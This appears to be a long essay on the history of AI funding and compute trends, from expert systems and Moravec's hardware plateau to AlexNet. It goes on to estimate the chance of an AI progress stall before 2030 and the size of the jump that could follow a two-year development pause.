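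### Expert systems

Funding returned for programs called expert systems. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which a separate program applied to each new case. One well-known system, R1, worked out which parts should go into each minicomputer ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation. Investment reached about $1 billion a year in 1985. Japan had started a ten-year national programme in 1982, and the US Department of Defense responded with one that cost $1 billion over the following decade.

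Interviewing experts and encoding their answers was slow and expensive. The systems could not learn, so engineers had to update the rules by hand. Answers became unreliable for cases near the edge of what the rules covered. Senator adds that even a system that worked often saved little. For example, diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnosed well did not make doctors much more productive.

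Some companies had built special computers to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. Companies such as Sun, which had far more customers, sold general-purpose workstations that overtook these machines at much lower prices. Lisp Machines, Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and its larger rival Symbolics in 1993. Companies that sold expert systems without the knowledge, leaving customers to add it, also did badly, because adding the knowledge was the expensive part. Senator dates this second winter from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

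The term "expert system" fell out of use faster than the technology did. At an annual conference on deployed AI applications, 8 of 21 papers had "expert" in their titles in 1991, but only 1 of 17 did in 1995. Meanwhile, Oracle and other database companies built rule-based processing into their products.

Both winters had internal and external causes. Funders left because the methods had run into real difficulties. Both winters ended within about ten years, which is short compared with the 18-year median in the AI Impacts collection of plateaus.

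### Thirty years at one MIPS

The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed slow computers for much of AI's lack of progress. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, or about 47% a year. But Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the computers running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) throughout that period.

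He thought this happened because the budget for each computer fell as fast as computer prices did. The approximate prices below come from Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998).

| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Price | Speed (MIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Supercomputer | $10 million | up to 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 mainframe | $1 million | just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX minicomputer | $100,000 | 1 |
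| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |
| 1998 | Personal computer | a few thousand dollars | 500 |

For a decade, AI researchers made do with old hardware, partly because of their budgets and partly because many more of them were sharing the machines. Moravec (2000) notes in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers during that time. After 1990 the price of a computer could hardly fall any further, so its speed began to rise, roughly doubling every year. Within a few years, programs could read print and recognise speech, and robots could drive across the country.

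In 1998, most AI researchers still worked on machines thousands of times slower than the biggest supercomputers, which ran at a few million MIPS.

Computer chess was the main exception to the freeze. Companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and the programs improved steadily from very weak play in 1956 to victory over Kasparov in 1997. This only partly supports Moravec, because chess programs gain an unusual amount of skill from faster hardware, and hippke's experiment suggests that a good enough program could have reached the same level on a 1994 desktop.

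John McCarthy, who had been Moravec's adviser, took the opposite view. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. He jokingly put the number needed at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In another exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998) discussed whose computer was supposed to matter. Robin Hanson observed that if it was the typical researcher's, the field could speed up by giving a few people supercomputers and firing everyone else.

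Later data seem to contradict Moravec, but they measure something different. An addendum to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates that the compute used to train notable learning systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, with hardly any slowdown during the AI winters. Moravec measured a computer's speed, whereas OpenAI measured all the calculation in a training run, which also depends on how long the run lasts. Doubling every two years for thirty years gives a factor of about 33,000, which longer runs alone could supply. On a computer of constant speed, a training run that took one second in 1960 would take nine hours in 1990, which is still practical. OpenAI's early figures are also accurate only to within about a factor of ten, and they leave out expert systems, which attracted much of the money in the 1980s.

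### Neural networks before and after 2012

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by numbers called weights, and training adjusts these a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten postcode digits. Training on 7,291 examples took three days on a workstation. In the 1990s banks used the network's successors to read cheques.

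The technology was therefore feasible and even on sale, but it stayed marginal. On the small data sets of the time, other methods often did as well and were easier to train and analyse.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, in an annual contest to label photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly everyone in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

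AlexNet's training took five or six days, not much longer than LeCun's, but involved several million times as much arithmetic. Assuming one operation per instruction, the same training would have taken about 15,000 years on one of Moravec's 1-MIPS computers and about 30 years on a 500-MIPS computer of 1998.

Graphics chips made the arithmetic for training neural networks cheap. To draw a video game, a chip does the same simple calculation for huge numbers of pixels at once, and training a neural network is mostly calculation of this kind. Gamers' purchases had funded decades of improvement in these chips, and the two cards used to train AlexNet cost about $500 each.

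The Toronto team also had far more data. Starting in 2007, Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues collected millions of photographs from the web and paid online workers to label them. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million of these.

Training methods had improved as well. In a network with many layers, the signal that tells each layer how to change used to fade on its way back from the output. AlexNet used a newer type of unit that passes the signal back at full strength whenever the unit is active. It also used dropout, which switches off random units during training and makes it harder for the network to memorise its examples.

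The change began before 2012. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues prefer 2010 as its starting date in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Researchers had proposed graphics chips for machine learning by 2005 and had trained networks of AlexNet's general type on them by 2006. Speech recognition researchers turned to neural networks between 2009 and 2012. By Epoch AI's estimates, a Google network published two months before AlexNet had used about a quarter more compute.

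AlexNet's gain in accuracy was large but not enormous by the standards of the AI Impacts study of jumps. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and at that pace AlexNet's gain would have taken about four years. However, two contests are weak evidence of a trend.

### Training compute before and after 2012

| Estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.4 times a year (1959 to 2012) | 11.5 times a year (2012 to 2018) |
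| Sevilla and colleagues | 1.5 times a year (1952 to 2010) | 4.3 times a year (2010 to 2022) |
| Epoch AI, largest systems only | not estimated | 5.3 times a year (2010 to 2024) |

All three estimates show much faster growth after the change, but the later two are considerably lower than the first. OpenAI calculated its rate from 15 systems, ending with some game-playing ones that used very large amounts of compute, while Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems. For the years OpenAI had covered, they found a similar doubling time, 3.7 months instead of 3.4, so most of the difference comes from slower growth afterwards.

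OpenAI's analysis became famous for a 300,000-fold increase in compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Epoch AI's current table gives AlphaGo Zero only about 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, presumably because it no longer counts the compute that generated the practice games. OpenAI's estimate of the growth rate holds up better. Google's translation system of September 2016 used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, an increase of about 11-fold a year.

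### Was this an overhang?

OpenAI calculated the compute used by the same two systems. AlexNet needed two cards for about five and a half days, or 11 card-days. The translation system needed roughly 27,000 card-days on cards about five times as fast, though the 27,000 includes a guess about how much more data the commercial version used. Better chips therefore account for a factor of about 5 in the increase, and using more chips for longer accounts for a factor of about 2,500.

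The growth came mainly from spending. AlexNet's cards cost about $1,000. By 2018, OpenAI believed the largest training runs used hardware worth several million dollars. Google could have afforded that in 2012, but nobody had yet shown it was worth doing.

This looks a lot like an overhang. An input had improved for another market while AI researchers were using very little of it. Once they had a good reason to use more, their use grew far faster than the input was improving. Epoch AI suggests this explanation for 2010 to 2018. After that, training runs could not grow much more without large, purpose-built clusters of chips, and the growth of the largest systems slowed to about 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI is not confident in the explanation, and its date for the slowdown depends on which systems it includes.

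McCarthy's side of the old argument still has some merit, because better methods also contributed. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Switzerland set a record for reading handwritten digits by running a plain neural network and the standard 1980s training procedure on graphics cards, so compute had been the main thing missing for that task. But OpenAI later estimated that the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, beat a 2014 translation system with 61 times less training compute. Growth of 10 times a year would have multiplied compute by 1,000 over those three years, so the gain from methods was smaller but still substantial in this one example, which is favourable to methods.

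The change was also slow. Seven years passed between the first proposals to use graphics chips and AlexNet, and it took about six more for spending to catch up with what large companies could easily afford. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute began to grow faster around 2010, but found no sudden jump. Growth was gradual partly because researchers had to learn how to divide the work among many chips. Until 2014 most used between one and eight. From 2014 to 2016 they used up to a hundred, but adding more brought little benefit until they found better ways to divide the work.

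The other difficulty is that training compute had not stalled. It had grown at about the pace of hardware for fifty years, so there was no earlier trend to return to. It then rose above its old path, and the compute used to train leading language models is still growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). An overhang should run out, as it did for the jet cars after two years. It can explain the growth up to about 2018, but the growth since then has come mostly from new investment attracted by the success of neural networks.

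## What could stall AI now, and how likely that is

AI's growth since about 2018 has depended on investors' money, and investors have left the field twice before. Older technologies stalled for other reasons. Concorde cost too much to fly, Apollo had served its political purpose, and electric cars lacked a good enough battery for most of a century. All of these causes could affect AI too, and some already do on a small scale.

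### Four paths to 2030

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, described four paths that AI could take. They drew on published research, trend lines and interviews with experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used the same paths in that year's *International AI Safety Report* and gave each one a historical analogue:

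| Path | AI in 2030 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human support | Airliner speed, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Moore's law |
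| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the paths, because they thought the evidence could not rule any of them out. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and includes none in which it stops.

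The OECD's evidence ends in October 2025, and its "stalls" path has AI performing roughly as well in 2030 as it did then. Better models have come out since, so that path is already ruled out by any measure of frontier performance. If AI stalled today, it would still perform at least as well as the "slows" path projects for 2030.

### Has progress already slowed?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon of leading models rose from a few seconds in 2019 to about two and a half hours in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months.

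Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well:

time horizon = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here k sets how fast the curve rises, and t₀ is the turning point, after which growth slows. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and estimated the turning point as 6 June 2025. The S-curve fit the data much more closely than METR's exponential did.

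The comparison favours the S-curve because it has an extra parameter to adjust. METR also fitted its line to logarithms, so an error of the same proportion counted equally for a weak early model and a strong recent one. Long before its turning point, an S-curve looks like an exponential, so the estimated ceiling depended on a handful of recent models.

A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. METR rated GPT-5, which came out two months after the supposed turning point, at about three hours, so the ceiling could hardly be above six. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR rated Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, double GPT-5.2's rating from two months earlier. Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, the same month as the paper with the S-curve. The 12-hour rating is imprecise because METR has few tasks that take a person that long, but the true figure would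 have to be six hours or less for the curve to hold.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which an AI's horizon is the product of two abilities, each with its own S-curve. One ability comes from training on huge amounts of text. The other is reasoning, or working through a problem step by step, which developers began to train deliberately in 2024. In this model, the first curve reached its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. Overall progress looked exponential only because reasoning improved as gains from the older method slowed, and growth ends if no third method arrives. Ge and colleagues did not offer this as a forecast, and they accept that exponential growth may continue.

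Measurements since June 2026 show no such turn. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October with access to its internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the calculation. An index that combines many benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models cuts the figure to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

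Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also points out that the acceleration is much less obvious in public models alone, whose record could have been read as one step up in an otherwise unchanged trend. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR and reached the conclusion in their title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

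Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not accelerated. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

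Companies have reasons to overstate or understate progress in such statements. But the disagreement is over whether progress is steady or faster than before, and nobody with access to internal data has reported a slowdown.

### Technical limits

AI models still learn little from experience once they are in use, and their reliability drops on long tasks. Hobbs and colleagues think developers may fix these weaknesses gradually or may get stuck on them. The fourth generation of optical fibre came late because it needed several design changes at once, and AI could face a similar delay if its next large gain needs several fixes together.

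Training models to reason works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and it is unclear how far the gains carry over to other work. Some of the recent rapid progress may also be temporary, because developers began with very little compute for this training and could increase it quickly. Once it takes up most of a company's compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that the time horizons of recent models double about every three and a half months, or grow tenfold a year, and predicts a return to doubling every seven months.

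Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study, has worked out what doubling the pace would require. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats AI performance as the product of training compute and methods. If methods used to supply between half and two-thirds of the growth, and compute is growing as before, methods must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast:

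(2 − 1/2) ÷ 1/2 = 3 and (2 − 1/3) ÷ 2/3 = 2.5

Finding better methods also takes experiments, which use compute. If researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain in output needs four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

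Her argument also shows how progress could slow again. Each new idea takes more work than the last, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the present pace. If it stayed at ten times, progress would gradually slow towards its 2024 and 2025 rate, which was too fast to call a stall.

The time people need to check AI's work could become another obstacle. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of AI agents to make progress in a given field. Within weeks the agents had produced so much that the two researchers expected a full review to take months. Computers can check proofs and benchmark scores, but someone still has to decide whether a new training method is safe to use in a product.

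Technical limits are the least predictable of the causes. Critics have named many, but Gusev and Bernal Neira note that new models have usually exceeded measured limits within months. They add that the trend "could still stop".

### Cost and revenue

By late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, and includes some items unrelated to AI. The build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

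OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, but it still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

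Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about an industry, since customers may have moved to a rival. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026.

Funding has to keep growing fast, because the cost of the compute for a leading training run grew by a factor of 2.8 a year from 2015 to 2024. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a run at about $500 million at the start of 2026. Four more years of growth at the old rate would bring it to about $31 billion, more than half of OpenAI's present annual revenue.

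Suppose that investors refused and spending on training runs stopped growing. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and 2.8 of that comes from spending. Better and cheaper chips supply the remaining factor of about 1.8 (5 ÷ 2.8). Bengio and colleagues estimate that methods improve about threefold a year, with a range of two to six. The combined gain would fall from

5 × 3 = 15 times a year

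to

1.8 × 3 = 5.4 times a year

On a logarithmic scale, which suits AI benchmarks better, that is about 60% of the present pace. Progress would probably slow by more than this, because companies short of money would also cut the experiments that lead to better methods. But a spending freeze alone, unlike the funding cuts of the AI winters, looks more like the OECD's "slows" path than its "stalls" path.

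Geng Li, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, has shown how an investment boom can overshoot even when investors are rational (Li 2026, *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?*). In his model, nobody knows how much a new technology will eventually raise productivity, and investors find out by building. Each time the new equipment pays off, they learn that the technology is at least that good. Under some starting beliefs, they also become more hopeful about how much better it might be, so they build faster until they have built too much.

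The dot-com boom ended with large amounts of unused optical fibre in the ground. In the first quarter of 2026, American investment in equipment and intellectual property, as a share of GDP, was only slightly below its 2000 peak. Li does not predict a bust and doesn't think governments should necessarily curb investment to avoid one. The model treats the economy as one firm, though Li thinks a winner-takes-all race among many firms could produce the same kind of boom.

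### Satisfied demand and the speed of airliners

Airliner speed levelled off even though engineers knew how to build a faster airliner, and did build one, Concorde. This resembles an AI stall in which better models are feasible but too few people will pay for them. Bengio and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to "practical limitations", but they use it to illustrate a different path, on which AI's present methods reach fundamental limits.

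OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the closest parallel in AI to Concorde. It took a great deal of compute to train and improved about as much as the scaling laws (the observed relationships between a model's compute and its performance) predicted, but OpenAI discontinued it. Its successor, GPT-5, outperformed it on a range of tests and probably took less compute to train, whereas airliner makers never found a cheaper way to fly faster.

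AI's scaling laws have also shown no jump so far like the one in aircraft fuel use above the speed of sound. As models grew a millionfold, tenfold increases in compute have kept bringing predictable improvements in technical scores, although customers may not value each improvement equally.

Some AI customers seem satisfied with current models. Many people who pay for the best tools use only a fraction of what those tools can do, and many companies struggle to put AI to work. A better model may be worth little to someone who wants help with emails. Such customers could even make frontier models harder to fund, because they could switch to a cheaper rival. The training compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match today's model in two years with an eighth of the compute and charge less.

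But AI developers are among the most eager users of their own models. A better model can speed up an AI company's research, whereas a Mach 2 airliner would not have sped up Boeing's design work. Anthropic would therefore have a reason to build a better model even if it could not sell it, as long as it could still raise the money. Satisfied demand looks more likely to stall the models that ordinary people use than the best models inside the companies.

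### Power, chips and data

AI needs several inputs at once, whereas record-car builders were waiting for one, the jet engine. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, the output of roughly four to fourteen reactors like those at Vogtle. Power companies and developers are already building for runs of about 10 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues therefore doubt that power will stop the growth of compute before the end of the decade, and Hobbs and colleagues expect it to start limiting that growth around 2030.

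Chips are probably sufficient for about as long. By one estimate, a single developer owns between 10% and 40% of the world's AI chips. A developer could grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share, but this could increase its compute at most 2.5 to 10 times. After that, its compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply, and a new chip factory takes three to five years to build.

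Bengio and colleagues give figures for compute that are hard to reconcile. They say that training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits, which is about 2.6-fold a year over five years. They also say that the present growth of fivefold a year could continue until about then, which would mean roughly 3,000-fold. If the lower figure is right, the supply of inputs would already be slowing AI down this decade, without stopping it.

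Developers have nearly used up the high-quality text on the public internet and are turning to images, video and data generated by AI models. Generated data works well where a computer can check it, but elsewhere errors can build up from one generation of models to the next.

A shortage of any of these would probably slow growth. Electric cars disappeared because no battery of the time could do the job at all, whereas an AI developer with half the chips it wanted could still train a better model than its last.

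### Politics and war

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government's scheme for examining new models is officially voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes it as licensing in practice.

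The withdrawal interrupted use of the models but had no visible effect on the frontier measure, since the year in which METR measured faster progress at Anthropic includes those 19 days. But it showed that a government can take a leading model off the market within days, under laws written for another purpose. A longer order would cut the developer's revenue, and eventually its research.

Opposition to data centres could also slow AI. In Chile it halted one project until the developer dealt with concerns about water. In the American elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned against high electricity bills, which many voters blame on data centres, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though President Trump would still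 have to sign it.

Nuclear power faced a similar mixture of local fear and tightening rules, and it never recovered its early pace in the United States. But a training run can happen almost anywhere with power and a fast connection, while a reactor has to be near the people who use its electricity. AI companies turned away by one town can try another town or country, which makes local opposition less likely to stall AI and more likely to raise its costs.

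International rivalry helps keep AI moving, just as it ended the 1958 halt in nuclear testing. But rivalry could also lead to war, and several of the AI Impacts plateaus began in wartime. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a war there could cut off the supply for years.

### From the historical rate to a forecast

In the AI Impacts collection, stalls began at a rate of about 4% a year, or roughly 2% after adjusting for a guess at the technologies it left out. At 2%, the chance of one beginning within three years is 6%. That rate comes from technologies that people worked on at an ordinary pace.

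Suppose, as a guess, that half of the 2% comes from internal stalls, which more work can end, and half from external ones. A field that does k ordinary years' work in each calendar year reaches its technical obstacles k times as soon and clears them k times as fast. Suppose also that a stall averages 21 years at the ordinary pace and is equally likely to end at any time. The yearly rate of internal stalls that last at least two years is then

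1% × k × e^(−2k/21)

Adding external stalls of the same length gives:

| Ordinary years of work per year (k) | Stalls of two years or more, per year | Chance that one begins within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 5% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 9% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 13% |
| 30 | 2.6% | 8% |

Increasing effort up to about ten times the ordinary level makes a two-year stall more likely, because the field runs into obstacles sooner. Increases beyond that make such a stall less likely, because researchers clear most obstacles in under two years.

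Nobody has measured k for AI. If k was around three before AI began to help with its own research, and Cotra is right that methods now improve two to three times as fast, k is now between six and nine, close to the worst point in the table. By this estimate, AI's help does not yet make a stall less likely. If that help became several times stronger, it would, and the remaining risk would come mostly from money, politics and war.

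The incentives are much better than they were for most stalled technologies. Several rich companies and at least two governments are competing over AI, whereas crewed lunar flight had a single customer and hardly anyone needed a faster record car. But the scale of the investment and the reliance on Taiwan make a stall more likely. Halving the external rate would lower the 13% to 12%, and doubling it would raise it to 16%, so the estimate doesn't depend heavily on this judgement.

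AI's recent rapid progress is also only mildly reassuring, since the record for laser intensity stalled straight after a very fast rise. The absence of a stall since AlexNet in 2012 doesn't settle much either, because a technology with a 4.8% chance of stalling each year has about an even chance of going fourteen years without a stall.

The largest uncertainty is the starting rate. Using the uncorrected 4% would roughly double all these figures, to as much as 25%, while using a rate from the cost databases, in which whole fields rarely stop improving, would cut them to a few per cent. A reasonable central estimate is about a one in ten chance that, before the end of 2029, AI enters a stall lasting two years or more. A slowdown is considerably more likely, because a pause in spending growth would be enough to cause one.

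Published forecasts rarely give a figure for a plateau. Bengio and colleagues instead cite a pilot survey on acceleration, in which AI forecasters gave a 20% chance that six years of progress would happen in two, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. METR later found about two years of progress in one at Anthropic, which is less than that threefold speed-up.

One forecast that does cover plateaus, the German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), gives a 5% chance of a plateau over 36 months, a 50% chance of progress at the recent pace and a 45% chance of faster progress. The institute's experts last reviewed these figures in August, before METR published its findings.

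appliedAI's 5% is half of the one-in-ten estimate, but it is for a narrower event, a plateau with only marginal improvement over the whole 36 months. That stall would have to begin almost at once. The calculation above gives a 2% to 5% chance that a stall of at least two years begins within the next twelve months. The two estimates roughly agree, though partly by luck, because many of the inputs are guesses.

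## How large a jump could follow a pause in AI

Governments could also stall AI deliberately. If they agreed to pause its development for two years, people could estimate beforehand how far AI would jump afterward, because researchers track how fast most of its inputs are growing. The jump would depend mainly on what stopped. If only the largest training runs stopped, new chips would pile up, and they could bring eight or nine months' worth of progress soon after the pause ended. If chip production stopped as well, there would be hardly any jump.

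### How fast the inputs are growing

| Input | Growth per year | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5 times | 4 to 6 |
| Capacity of all the world's AI chips | 2.6 times | up to 3.3 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Methods | 3 times | 1.6 to 10 |

The fivefold figure for training runs is an average since 2020. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, which trained Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations.

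The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Total capacity roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put annual growth at 2.6 times. Capacity is growing because big technology companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and because each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance than it did a year earlier, as Epoch AI estimates. Together these give growth of 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5 times a year, close to the measured rate.

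Computing performance per dollar improves unevenly. It rose little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. A pause that ended just after such a change would make more computing power available than the average rate of improvement suggests.

The computing power used in training runs has grown faster than the chip supply, partly because the runs now last longer. Epoch AI thinks longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. Leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. If the two largest developers started with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years.

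Methods are the hardest input to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, points out that three estimates of their yearly improvement nearly agree. Epoch AI's older finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months implies a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Dario Amodei has guessed fourfold, and *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates threefold.

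Other estimates count different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, includes the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to reason. Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with a range from 2 to 50. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates only a 1.6-fold gain a year, but leaves out gains from better data and larger models. Ho thinks better data may have caused much of the progress that people credit to algorithms.

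### Three versions of a two-year pause

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. At the rates above it grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year, so two years without a pause would multiply it by 225. A gain of G is then worth

years of progress = log G ÷ log 15

so a doubling is worth about three months.

Under a **training cap**, the law forbids any training run larger than today's largest. Developers still train new models up to that size, research continues, and factories keep making chips. Under a **chip halt**, the cap applies and factories stop making AI chips, but research continues using existing chips. Under a **full halt**, research stops too, and companies can only run the models they have.

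AI can keep improving under a training cap. Two years of better methods multiply effective compute by 9, and developers can use those methods immediately in models below the cap. They miss the 25-fold growth in training compute that would otherwise have occurred. Meanwhile, the world's chip capacity grows by a factor of 2.6² = 6.8. When the cap ends, a developer could start a run about seven times larger than any before it, without running it for longer or using a larger share of its chips.

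Under a chip halt, no such stockpile builds up, and research slows because experiments need compute. If research output rises with the square root of experimental compute, as Ajeya Cotra assumes, methods would improve about fourfold in two years instead of ninefold.

| | Training cap | Chip halt | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in chips during the pause | 6.8 times | none | none |
| Gain from methods during the pause | 9 times | about 4 times | none |
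| Gap to the old trend when the pause ends | 25 times (1.2 years) | 56 times (1.5 years) | 225 times (2 years) |
| Jump the new chips allow | 6.8 times (0.7 years) | none | none |
| Gap left after the jump | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 2 years |

The most restrictive pause therefore leaves the largest gap and the smallest jump. It could even end in a step backwards if researchers lost their skills at the rate the aircraft records suggest.

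The 0.7-year figure gets smaller the faster methods improve. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, the stockpiled chips would be worth six months of progress, and at Gundlach's rate of 1.6-fold a year, they would be worth eleven. If progress at the leading companies has doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, and compute is growing no faster than before, the chips would be worth about four months.

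The half-year gap left after a training cap may also be overestimated, because training compute might not have kept growing fivefold. If it had grown only as fast as the chip supply, the stockpile would close the whole compute gap, and the jump would be worth about eleven months.

Some methods also work better in larger runs. In an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues that Ho describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. An idea that improved as much with scale would add a factor of about 2.2 when runs became 6.8 times larger, which would raise the jump from 0.7 years to one year. But just two changes, one of them the Transformer, supplied most of the gains in that study, and researchers might not recognise such an idea without large runs to test it in.

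### Training and testing

The new chips would make no difference until a developer had trained a model on them. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train on about 25,000 chips, according to leaked data that Transformer reported, and OpenAI then spent about six months on testing and safety work before releasing it. A developer that had prepared its run during the pause could start training the day the cap ended. If training took three months and testing took one to six, the public would get the new model four to nine months after that day.

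People outside the company would thus see eight or nine months' worth of progress in four to nine months, which is between one and two times the ordinary pace. The developer would have the model after three months and could use it for research before anyone else saw it.

Safety researchers might worry more about the size of the single step than about the average pace, because they would have no intermediate models to study. But a training run seven times larger than the last is still a smaller step in compute than the roughly tenfold step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

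Closing the remaining gap would be harder, and would take another 3.7-fold increase in computation. A run long enough to provide it would last nearly a year, and by then better chips and methods would be available. The developer could also put more of its chips into one run, but it needs them for other work. In 2025 a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer "would be pretty irresponsible."

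The delay would last longer after a chip halt. Significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The largest data centres take just under two years to go from empty land to operation. If chip designers kept working during the halt, chips would offer about 2.2 times as much performance per dollar (1.49²) by the time factories restarted. These chips would eventually cut the hardware delay from 24 months to about 14, but only as fast as companies could build and install them.

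### Would chipmakers keep building?

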